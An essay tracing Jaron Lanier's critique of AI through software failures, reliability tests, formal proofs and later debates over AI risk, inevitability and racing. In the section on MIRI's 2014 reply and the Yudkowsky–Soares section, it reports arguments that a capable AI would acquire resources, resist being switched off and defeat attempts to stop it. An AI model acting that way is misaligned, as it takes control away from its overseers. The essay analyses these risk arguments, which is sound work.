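On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a small update to computers running Windows. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed, and the failure grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike later explained that its new file referred to 21 inputs, but the program on each computer supplied only 20. Trying to read the twenty-first made the program read memory outside its input data, which crashed Windows.

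This is almost exactly the failure that Lanier had described in 2003, in which one part of a system changes the format of its messages and another part still expects the old one. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not stay on long enough to receive the correction, and staff had to repair them by hand. The mismatch affected fewer than 1 per cent of Windows computers but disrupted much of the world's air travel. The episode shows that software was still brittle after a quarter of a century of faster chips. It does not prove that brittleness is incurable, because the company could have prevented the failure with better tests and by sending the update to a few machines first.

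Trained systems have their own reliability problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 85.8 per cent when a model had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. Visual errors made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped much less with these than with errors in reasoning about text.

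Much of this fall is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 88.5 per cent of the time. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions because a leading model's failure on them would be surprising, so the test looks for weak spots and does not measure how often models fail in ordinary use. Yet the same five models always got at least one answer right when they had four chances at a family, so they had the ability but did not apply it every time. The programs Lanier described failed completely and in the same way until somebody fixed them, whereas these models fail occasionally and may succeed on the next attempt. Occasional failure is much easier to live with for a user who can check the answer, but it may be worse for one who cannot.

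Later measurements help to settle the dispute between Lanier and Kurzweil over whether computers had become slower to respond to a keypress. In *Computer latency: 1977–2017* (2017), the programmer Dan Luu filmed old and new machines with high-speed cameras and timed the gap between pressing a key and seeing the letter in a simple text window:

| Machine | Year | Delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
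| Apple IIe | 1983 | 30 |
| Symbolics 3620 workstation | 1986 | 300 |
| iMac G4 with Mac OS 9 | 2002 | 70 |
| iMac G4 with Mac OS X | 2002 | 120 |
| Custom desktop with a very fast screen | 2014 | 50 |
| Lenovo laptop with Windows | 2016 | 150 |

Lanier was right about common home computers. An Apple IIe responded to a keypress faster than an iMac made almost twenty years later, and that iMac was slower with its newer operating system than with its older one. He would have been wrong about an expensive workstation like the Symbolics. The sample is small, and a fast screen makes a large difference, but nothing in the sample suggests that faster processors alone shorten response times. Luu traced much of the delay to the many layers between the key and the screen, but sided with Kurzweil in accepting that most of the added complexity gave users something in return.

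### Proof as a remedy for brittleness

Parnas thought nobody could trust a large program because testers can never try all its states. A mathematical proof can cover every state, just as a proof about all triangles does not need to measure each one. Programmers have known this since the 1960s but have rarely written such proofs, because they are long and tedious. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the core of a small operating system, meets its specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, for a program of about 8,700 lines, and took roughly twenty person-years.

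AI has changed how much work it takes to write long proofs. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day the people who maintain Lean and its mathematics library certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). At seL4's rate of 10,000 lines per person-year, writing that much by hand would have taken 1,700 person-years.

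By Lanier's reasoning, 17 million lines of anything should have been a disaster, because a small incompatibility in any part could ruin the whole. In this case brittleness was useful, because a mistake in any step would have made the check fail. Nobody had to trust the lines or the machine that wrote them, only the checker, which has a small core, and the statement of what had been proved. The length was also unnecessary, since a version of 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent as long, appeared five days later. Wirth would have taken this as support for his view that bloat is avoidable.

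The same method could make ordinary software much more dependable. Trying to prove that CrowdStrike's program never reads an input it does not have would have exposed the error before anybody installed the update. AI is well suited to this work because a model that succeeds only some of the time can keep trying until the checker accepts the result.

But a proof guarantees only that a program matches its specification. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state, and mathematicians had agreed on its meaning for more than a century. A hospital's record system has no such short, agreed statement, and the people who use it may disagree about what it should do or change their minds. No proof could have shown that Word was wrong to capitalise the "i" in Lanier's "tele-i", since the program was doing what its designers intended.

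## Later influence of the critique, and the dispute over whether advanced AI is inevitable

After 2000, Lanier gradually came to focus on software that works as its designers intended but still serves its users badly. He wrote less about crashes than about what happens when people treat a program as a mind.

At 44, Lanier gave The Sun Magazine an example that his 2000 essay lacked. Microsoft had hired a friend of his to bring artificial intelligence into Word, and the friend was partly responsible for the feature that retypes what a user has just written. The example connects an annoying feature with an attempt to build artificial intelligence, but it doesn't show that a creed shaped the whole program. Lanier added that designers' assumptions can also do good. The idealists who built the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, gave it no central authority, which later let almost anyone publish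 on the web. But the inventors of email trusted people too much, which led to spam.

### The crowd as a false mind

Lanier published "Digital Maoism" on Edge on 30 May 2006. Edge's *Q & A With Jaron Lanier* (2006) treated it as a successor to the 2000 essay and reported that it "roiled the Internet". Lanier had criticized treating computers as minds, and he now criticized treating crowds that way. He objected to the belief that software can combine anonymous contributions into a collective wiser than any of its members. His main example was Wikipedia, where the article about him called him a film director because he had once made a short experimental film. Whenever he removed the claim, somebody put it back.

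Lanier accepted that crowds can be clever if someone outside the crowd frames the question, the answer is simple, such as a single number, and individuals control the quality of the information. A case from 1906 fits the first two conditions. At a livestock fair, 787 people guessed what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed, and the statistician Francis Galton found that the middle guess was within 1 per cent of the actual weight. If people's errors are independent, the error of their average shrinks with the square root of the number of guesses, so the average of 787 guesses is about 28 times as accurate as a single guess. Averaging does not reduce errors that everyone shares. Competing versions of an encyclopaedia article about a living person cannot be averaged in this way, because one version has to be chosen.

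Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, replied that neither he nor any prominent Wikipedian he knew of held the belief Lanier attributed to them. Wikipedia was also better than its critics expected. In December 2005, experts who checked 42 science articles for the journal *Nature* found about four mistakes per article in Wikipedia and three in Britannica. As in 2000, Lanier had described a real attitude among enthusiasts but attributed it to people who did not necessarily share it.

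His first book, *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), applied the idea of lock-in to people. A colleague had casually designed MIDI to describe the notes of a keyboard synthesiser, and it became the standard way for software to represent music because it was available and easy to build on. Lanier feared that people were becoming like MIDI notes, limited to what a computer can represent. Facebook, for example, asked members to describe themselves in fixed fields. This produced what he called "multiple-choice identities", which were easy to sell to advertisers.

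Ehrenreich, who reviewed the book for the Los Angeles Times, thought that Lanier was at his best with such details and weaker on their causes. Lanier attributed the commercialisation of the web entirely to programmers who did not value human expression, and he passed up opportunities to criticise the market. This is a serious gap in an argument about responsibility. A programmer may have designed the fixed fields, but investors and advertisers paid for them, and a more humane programmer might have lost the job. Lanier's next book, *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), was about money.

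### The conversation with Yudkowsky

In November 2008 Lanier and Yudkowsky recorded a video conversation of almost 85 minutes. The topics listed in *A Thoughtful Discussion Regarding The Specter Of Artificial Intelligence* (2008) included whether people are machines, whether explaining consciousness has any point, and whether Clippy was a pure expression of AI culture. Clippy was the animated paper clip that gave Microsoft Office users unwanted advice.

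Lanier accused researchers who wanted to build general intelligence of thinking religiously. Yudkowsky took this to mean that one of his beliefs was false and wanted to know which, but he did not get a clear answer. Most commenters on *bhtv jaron lanier and yudkowsky* sided with Yudkowsky, and several complained that Lanier laughed instead of arguing. One commenter who had met Lanier thought the laughter was polite frustration from a man who kept saying he had been having this discussion for decades.

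Another reader made a better argument than Lanier had in the conversation. The reader argued that science works well when a problem has one unknown among many known facts. Someone who tackles the whole of intelligence at once has to reason from a mixture that is perhaps half fact, which resembles theology even if none of the individual claims is false. This is a fair criticism of anyone who is confident about what a future machine will do, and equally of anyone who is confident that no such machine is coming.

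Their admirers continued the dispute. In 2021 the economist Glen Weyl, a frequent co-author of Lanier's, argued with the blogger Scott Alexander, a member of the movement that had formed around Yudkowsky's writings on rationality. Weyl thought that technologists should build tools that extend people's abilities, as a bicycle does, instead of replacing them. Alexander's defenders answered that nobody had given a rule for telling the two kinds of tool apart. They had a point, since a spreadsheet both replaces a clerk's arithmetic and extends what an accountant can do.

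A member of the web forum Yudkowsky had founded then turned the 2000 essay into a half-serious diagnostic test. A person scored one point for treating the singularity as an article of faith, one for campus imperialism and one for spending at least half their working time on AI, and lost a point for trying to augment human intelligence. Two points were enough to count as a cybernetic totalist, and Kurzweil scored three. Yudkowsky scored no more than one, even on a harsh reading, because he no longer treated the singularity as destiny and had spent years trying to teach people to think better. The forum member admitted to being biased, but the test still shows how poorly the 2000 label fitted the person who became the best-known advocate of taking superintelligence seriously.

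### Unpaid translators

By 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk were warning that artificial intelligence might threaten human existence. Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, replied that people who feared AI and people who welcomed it were telling the same story. He thought AI would probably be less dangerous if it were real than it was as a "fake thing". The fake part was the story about a new creature that people had attached to some useful techniques. He loved research on such techniques and had been chief scientist of the company whose purchase brought Google into face recognition.

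One of his examples was the recommendation engine, which suggests films, books or romantic partners by finding patterns in what other people chose. If those people were also following recommendations, the program is partly measuring its own influence. Lanier argued that such a system would be legitimate only if it also had data on people it had not influenced. In his view no such group remained, so nobody could tell whether the program was measuring people's choices or manipulating them.

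He was right about the effect but too pessimistic about measuring it. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment in which more than 14,000 people listened to 48 unknown songs and chose which to download. Some participants saw only the titles. The researchers divided the others among eight separate "worlds", where each person could see how often earlier members of the same world had downloaded each song. Popularity became more unequal in these worlds, and different songs won in different worlds, although the best songs seldom did badly. A company could run a similar test on its own customers by withholding recommendations from a random few. Outsiders cannot force it to run the test or publish the results, which is the harder problem.

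Lanier's most important example was automatic translation. Researchers had spent decades looking for a compact set of rules for translating one language into another. In the 1990s a group at IBM and others had more success with statistics. Their programs looked up how human translators had translated similar phrases and combined the most likely results. Because slang and current events change daily, companies had to keep collecting new examples. Lanier estimated that these came from millions of translators who did not know they were helping. The companies presented the service as a clever machine and paid the translators nothing for the examples.

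Lanier answered the objection that new technology has always destroyed some jobs by contrasting translators with the makers of buggy whips, who lost their trade when cars replaced carriages. Nobody needed the whips any more, but the translation program still needed translators. He also rejected the reply that free services compensated them. A musician who lives from one performance to the next earns nothing on a day when she is ill. Savings, property and steady employment exist because people get ill and old, and a free translation program provides none of them.

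This changed his critique more than he acknowledged. In 2000 he had argued that belief in machine minds made poor software look clever. Now the software was good, and he argued that the belief kept people from noticing whose work had made it good. The new argument did not require programs to stay brittle, and if anything it became more urgent as they improved, since a better program takes more of the translators' work. But Lanier gave no figures for the fall in translators' pay, and he did not separate the effect of using their translations without payment from the effect of competition from a cheap program. A program trained entirely on the work of well-paid translators would still have reduced the demand for ordinary translation.

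### What the replies of 2014 disputed

Lanier imagined cheap 3-D-printed drones that can find and kill people. In one version of the thought experiment, terrorists or disaffected teenagers send them out, and in the other an AI does. The harm is the same in both, so he concluded that society should control the "actuator", the part that acts on the physical world, and that worrying about the algorithm was a distraction.

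The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded under an earlier name, replied in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) that this was like saying humans rule the planet because of their actuators and not their intelligence. In his thought experiment, Lanier had assumed that the drones already existed and that both parties used them equally well, but a more intelligent opponent could design a better drone, hide the factory, or persuade somebody to build it. Lanier's advice is still useful where a few actuators matter a great deal. For instance, a company that makes DNA to order can refuse to produce the genes of a deadly virus without asking whether the customer is a terrorist or a program.

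MIRI also answered Kevin Kelly's remark that AIs had not yet made a decision their creators regretted. It cited the trading algorithms that had nearly bankrupted the firm Knight Capital faster than any person could react. This example suits Lanier's argument better, because old code and a careless update did the damage, with no intelligence involved. In August 2012 Knight installed new software on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth. On that server, an instruction meant for the new program activated code that the firm had stopped using years before. Knight lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

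Other contributors had assumed that the fear of AI rested on extrapolating Moore's law, as much of the excitement had in 2000. MIRI denied this, describing progress in AI as uneven. It cited a survey of leading AI researchers whose median estimates gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2024, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2070. MIRI's own staff expected human-level AI later than those estimates, but they wanted safety work to start early because they thought it might take decades.

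Their argument was about goals. The psychologist Steven Pinker had objected that a clever machine need not want to dominate anyone, since such ambition is a product of human evolution. MIRI agreed, but pointed out that a machine built only to calculate digits of pi could calculate more of them if it had more computers and nobody could switch it off. Almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to acquire resources and protect itself. The computer scientist Stuart Russell added on Edge that a machine pursuing an incomplete description of what people want will often sacrifice whatever the description leaves out. Neither argument depends on the machine being conscious, alive or a person. Lanier had criticized as religious a story about a new form of life, so his criticism did not address the version of the danger that Russell and MIRI were defending.

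### From "ideology" to "there is no A.I."

Lanier and Weyl made the political side of the argument explicit in "AI Is an Ideology, Not a Technology", which *Wired* published on 15 March 2020. They described AI as the belief that technologies designed by a small elite can and should become independent of most people and eventually replace them. They thought that adopting this belief to win an AI race with China was a larger risk than losing the race, which some American officials feared. They offered Taiwan as an alternative because its government worked with citizens and volunteer programmers on digital projects. Lanier had blamed the creed for bad products in 2000, and he now also linked it to a concentration of power.

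Three years later, after ChatGPT had made language models famous, he published "There Is No A.I." in The New Yorker. He explained the title that May in an interview with Florence Read of UnHerd. A language model, he said, is a "giant mash-up" of people's writing, and it is more useful to see it as a collaboration among those people than as an alien intelligence. He admitted that both descriptions could be valid but preferred his own because people can act on it. If a chatbot produces something disturbing, its makers could trace the words to the soap opera or fan fiction they came from, and if it produces something valuable, they could pay the people whose work contributed most. Lanier calls this "data dignity".

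The size of each payment would depend heavily on how well a company could trace each person's contribution. Suppose a company takes in $100 billion a year and shares a tenth of it equally among a billion people whose writing it used. Each would receive $10. If it could identify the million people whose work mattered most and paid only them, each would receive $10,000. Identifying them is difficult because every training example slightly adjusts the same weights, and the finished model contains no record of whose writing changed what. Weyl and Lanier had suggested in 2018 that people should bargain through organisations similar to trade unions, which would at least avoid having to measure each person's share exactly.

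Courts have so far dealt with a narrower question. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training a model on lawfully acquired books was fair use. The settlement therefore compensated authors for the copying but gave them no continuing share of revenue from the model.

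The mash-up description also fits some systems better than others. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, started with the rules of chess and learned to beat the best existing program by playing against itself, without copying human games. Language models still need a great deal of human writing, but developers increasingly improve them by reinforcement learning, and when a model finds a proof this way, there may be no earlier human work whose author could be paid. Lanier could still say that people are inside the box, because people designed the tasks and the rewards, but those people are employees whom the company already pays.

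Lanier went further and told Read that such models contain no representation of ideas or meaning. This was already doubtful. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the positions of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the model chose moves that suited the altered board. An Othello board is a very simple idea, but the model represented it even though its training data included no description of a board.

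By this time Lanier no longer dismissed the danger. He told Read that he was "not anti-doomist" and that people might "confuse ourselves into extinction with our own code". But he declined to sign the March 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause training their largest models, because he thought it treated the technology as an alien entity and so gave regulators nothing definite to work on.

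Lanier's own comparison, however, suggests that people can halt a technology without believing it has a mind. He likened careless use of AI to the Boeing 737 Max, two of which crashed because of a flight-control system that Boeing had not properly explained to pilots. He said the system was useful and the harm came from the way Boeing had sold and documented it. But American regulators grounded the aircraft for twenty months while Boeing changed the system itself and airlines retrained their pilots.

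Since then Lanier has mainly refined the same position. His list of his writings includes a March 2025 article in *The New Yorker* about AI lovers and an April 2025 article in *Nature* on the "dangerous fantasies" behind the pursuit of superintelligent AI. His latest statement to attract much notice was on the podcast StarTalk in June 2026. *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration* (Boran, 2026) reports that he compared a language model to Wikipedia, except that the model's contributors are less visible and have mostly not volunteered. Wikipedia had been his chief example of people disappearing into a crowd twenty years earlier, but it was now the more honourable case because its authors had at least agreed to take part. He also noted with amusement that chatbots had been trained on so much writing about data dignity that they could produce fluent arguments for it.

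### Influence and resemblance

Many people have made similar arguments since 2000, but the clearest evidence of Lanier's influence comes from those who quote him or work with him. During the 2008 financial crisis, Edge's *Man Versus Machine* (2008) reproduced a press item on the power of computers over people's finances, which quoted his remark about machine autonomy and the abdication of responsibility. The remark was relevant because banks had priced loans using programs that few of their managers understood. Weyl, who has called Lanier one of his heroes, co-wrote *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021), which objects to the pursuit of autonomous systems that outperform people and warns that this pursuit concentrates power in an engineering elite. Lanier's ideas could easily have reached the paper through Weyl, although his co-authors had long records of their own on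 these subjects.

The critique's influence on the people who build AI is harder to judge. Lanier told Read that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had really liked "There Is No A.I." and said he mostly agreed with it. OpenAI still went on trying to build machines more capable than people, so Altman's approval seems to have had little effect on the company's goal.

Other recent works resemble Lanier's but need not have drawn on him. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that large models let people use information that others have accumulated, and that it is a mistake to regard them mainly as intelligent agents. This is very close to Lanier's account of human collaboration, but the paper bases it on the history of earlier technologies such as writing. *What Is Artificial Intelligence Anyway?* (Tarnoff, 2026) calls AI "both a technology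 and a theology", almost exactly the distinction Lanier drew in 2014. The physicist Adam Becker attacked Silicon Valley's hopes of immortality and space empires in a 2025 book, which Farrell reviewed in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025). The comparison with religion had been common for decades, so several writers could easily have reached it separately.

In 2024 Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued, as Lanier had, that a connected set of beliefs was shaping what companies build. They traced these beliefs to twentieth-century eugenics, whereas Lanier had traced them to computer science and Darwin. They coined the word TESCREAL from the initials of the seven movements they had in mind: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Their list is open to the same objection that people made to Lanier's, because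 it groups Kurzweil, who welcomes the singularity, with people who want to stop it.

Microsoft, where Lanier has worked since 2006, published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. According to *THE Journal*, it puts human control above capability and requires models to accept being shut down. Lanier had called his own approach to technology "humanistic" for at least twenty years. But his job is poor evidence that the code came from him, because he told Read that he has something like academic freedom at Microsoft and does not speak for the company. The code also focuses on controlling a powerful, partly independent system, a picture of AI he has been trying to replace.

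### A future "already written"

In 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, published the essay "The future of AI is already written". Their company makes training tasks for AI models and hopes eventually to automate all work. They compare civilisation to a stream running into a valley along the easiest path. They argue that people discover technologies in an order set by nature and by what is profitable, and that no one can steer the process for long. They conclude that full automation will come whatever anyone prefers, and that the real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for somebody else to do so.

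Their first piece of evidence, which is well established, is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. Such cases show that no single inventor is indispensable when many are looking for the same thing. They are much weaker evidence of what happens if a government or a treaty stops most of those people from looking, partly because the list cannot include inventions that were never made.

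The founders of Mechanize also pointed to the civilisations of the Americas, which developed farming, cities and states without contact with Europe or Asia. The similarity is striking, but only on a scale of thousands of years. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had a great capital city but no iron tools, which people in the Near East had used for more than 2,500 years. If development can run two millennia late in one place, a delay of twenty years is quite possible, and that would matter a great deal to anyone who wanted time to make AI safe.

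The essay's conclusion is also hard to reconcile with its title. If a company can hasten automation, the date is not fixed, and those who can bring it forward can presumably also delay it. Suppose each of five equally good teams would need twenty years on average to make a discovery alone, and luck decides which succeeds first. In the simplest model, the first success takes an average of 20 ÷ 5, or four years. If one team gives up, the average rises to 20 ÷ 4, or five years, so a single team's decision delays the expected discovery by a year.

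This is the closest anyone in the dispute comes to the doctrine that Lanier described in 2000, and he predicted that such a belief would help to fulfil itself. Psychologists have tested a related idea outside AI. Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons (2012) told participants that experts wanted lower speed limits in cities. Participants who heard that the change was definitely coming viewed it more favourably than a comparison group did, while those who heard that it was only very likely viewed it less favourably. Laurin (2018) found that people in San Francisco thought better of a ban on plastic water bottles just after it took effect than just before.

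People thus seem to accept what they cannot change and resist what they might still prevent. If they react to AI in the same way, telling them that advanced AI is inevitable would weaken support for regulation, while telling them that it is probable might strengthen it. It is far from certain that they would react this way, because a speed limit is a small inconvenience and losing a livelihood may be harder to accept.

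### When a race is worth running

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, published "Let's think about slowing down AI" in December 2022. She was puzzled that many people who thought AI might kill everyone had hardly considered delaying it. They often told her that nobody could stop a technology with so much economic value. She replied by listing valuable technologies that people had restrained, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and several kinds of medical research. In the 1970s, biologists voluntarily paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they agreed on safety rules.

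Grace's list shows that people do sometimes restrain technology, but it is weaker evidence that restraint would work for AI. Most of these limits were partial. France, for example, built nuclear power stations while Germany closed its own. A country without nuclear power can burn coal, but there may be no comparable substitute for a machine that does everyone's work. However, Grace was arguing for slowing AI down, and gaining time doesn't require stopping it everywhere forever.

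She also questioned the habit of calling AI an arms race. In an ordinary arms race each side prefers to be armed whatever the other does. But if the weapon is likely to kill its owner as well, being first is no prize. A made-up example shows where the difference lies. Give a country's future a value of 0 if AI kills everyone, 20 if a rival builds safe AI, 60 if nobody builds it, and 100 if the country builds safe AI itself. Let *p* be the chance that the AI kills everyone, whoever builds it, and *q* the chance that the rival will build it if the country does not. The country does better by building when

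100(1 − *p*) > 20*q*(1 − *p*) + 60(1 − *q*).

| Chance that the AI kills everyone | The country should build if the chance that its rival will do so is above |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0% (it should build in any case) |
| 50% | 20% |
| 70% | 56% |
| 90% | 86% |

When the danger is small, the country builds regardless of what it believes about its rival. When the danger is large, the decision depends almost entirely on how inevitable the technology seems. If the danger is 90 per cent, a government that is sure its rival will go ahead should race, while one that sees a one-in-four chance of restraint should not. If each government is sure the other will build, both will build, and both beliefs will turn out to be correct. To prevent this, a treaty has to give each side good reason to lower its estimate of *q*.

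### A catastrophe that people can refuse

Yudkowsky wrote in 2000 that somebody would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers train modern AI rather than design it in detail, so they cannot choose exactly what it will end up wanting. They say that a machine far more intelligent than people would probably want something that leaves no place for people, and that it would defeat any attempt to stop it. They add that researchers in other fields learn from their failures, but AI researchers would not survive this one to try again.

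Yudkowsky and Soares mean their title as a conditional. They think people can refuse to build superintelligence, as they have so far refused to fight a nuclear war. They propose an international ban under which nobody could own more than a few of the most powerful AI chips without inspection, and they suggest a limit of eight of the best chips of 2024. Governments would enforce the ban on countries that did not sign, by force if necessary.

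They also want to make it illegal to publish research on more efficient methods, because with such methods a limit on chips that was safe one year might not be safe a few years later. If the computing power needed for a given capability kept falling sixfold each year, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, it would fall by a factor of about 1,300 in four years. The ban on publishing is the hardest part of the plan, since inspectors can count chips in a warehouse but have no similar way to track ideas. A government that tried to enforce it would have to interfere with ordinary science far more than nuclear inspectors do.

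Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to become far more powerful than Lanier thinks it will, but they share his view that particular people in particular companies are responsible for deciding to build it. Lanier had feared that people who took machine minds seriously would stop resisting them, but Yudkowsky and Soares took them more seriously than almost anyone and asked governments to forbid them. The founders of Mechanize also expect powerful machines but draw the opposite conclusion. They disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares partly about how dangerous the machines would be and partly about whether people can act together.

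### The case for taking part

Anthropic stands between these two positions. The company has warned since its founding that advanced AI could be catastrophic, yet it builds some of the most advanced models. It bets that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be among the leaders, where they can study the most capable models and influence both rules and competitors.

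On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, The Next Web reported. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. By their count, more than a thousand people signed within a week. People could object to the company acting against its own warnings without sharing its fears, and the signatories included safety researchers, accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, and Steven Pinker, who had dismissed fears of power-hungry machines on Edge in 2014.

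Whether the bet is sound depends on numbers that nobody knows. In the earlier example, each team needs twenty years. Four teams might be careless, with a 50 per cent chance of disaster if one of them succeeds first, while a fifth team that joins them is more careful, with a 25 per cent chance. If all five are equally likely to succeed first, the fifth team lowers the overall risk from 50 to 45 per cent and brings the expected date a year closer. If its methods spread to the others, the risk falls further. But if the extra competition makes the other four hurry and raises their risk above about 56 per cent, the overall risk is higher than it was before the careful team joined.

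Anthropic's argument depends mostly on the claim that advanced AI is "coming anyway", and Anthropic's own progress helps make that claim true for its competitors. This does not make the company's reasoning dishonest, since it may be right about what the others would do, but the premise needs checking as circumstances change. Promising to pause alone would put the company at a disadvantage if its rivals carried on. It could instead promise to pause if they did too, with inspectors to confirm it. The company would lose very little if they refused, and the promise would show whether it was racing only because of the others.
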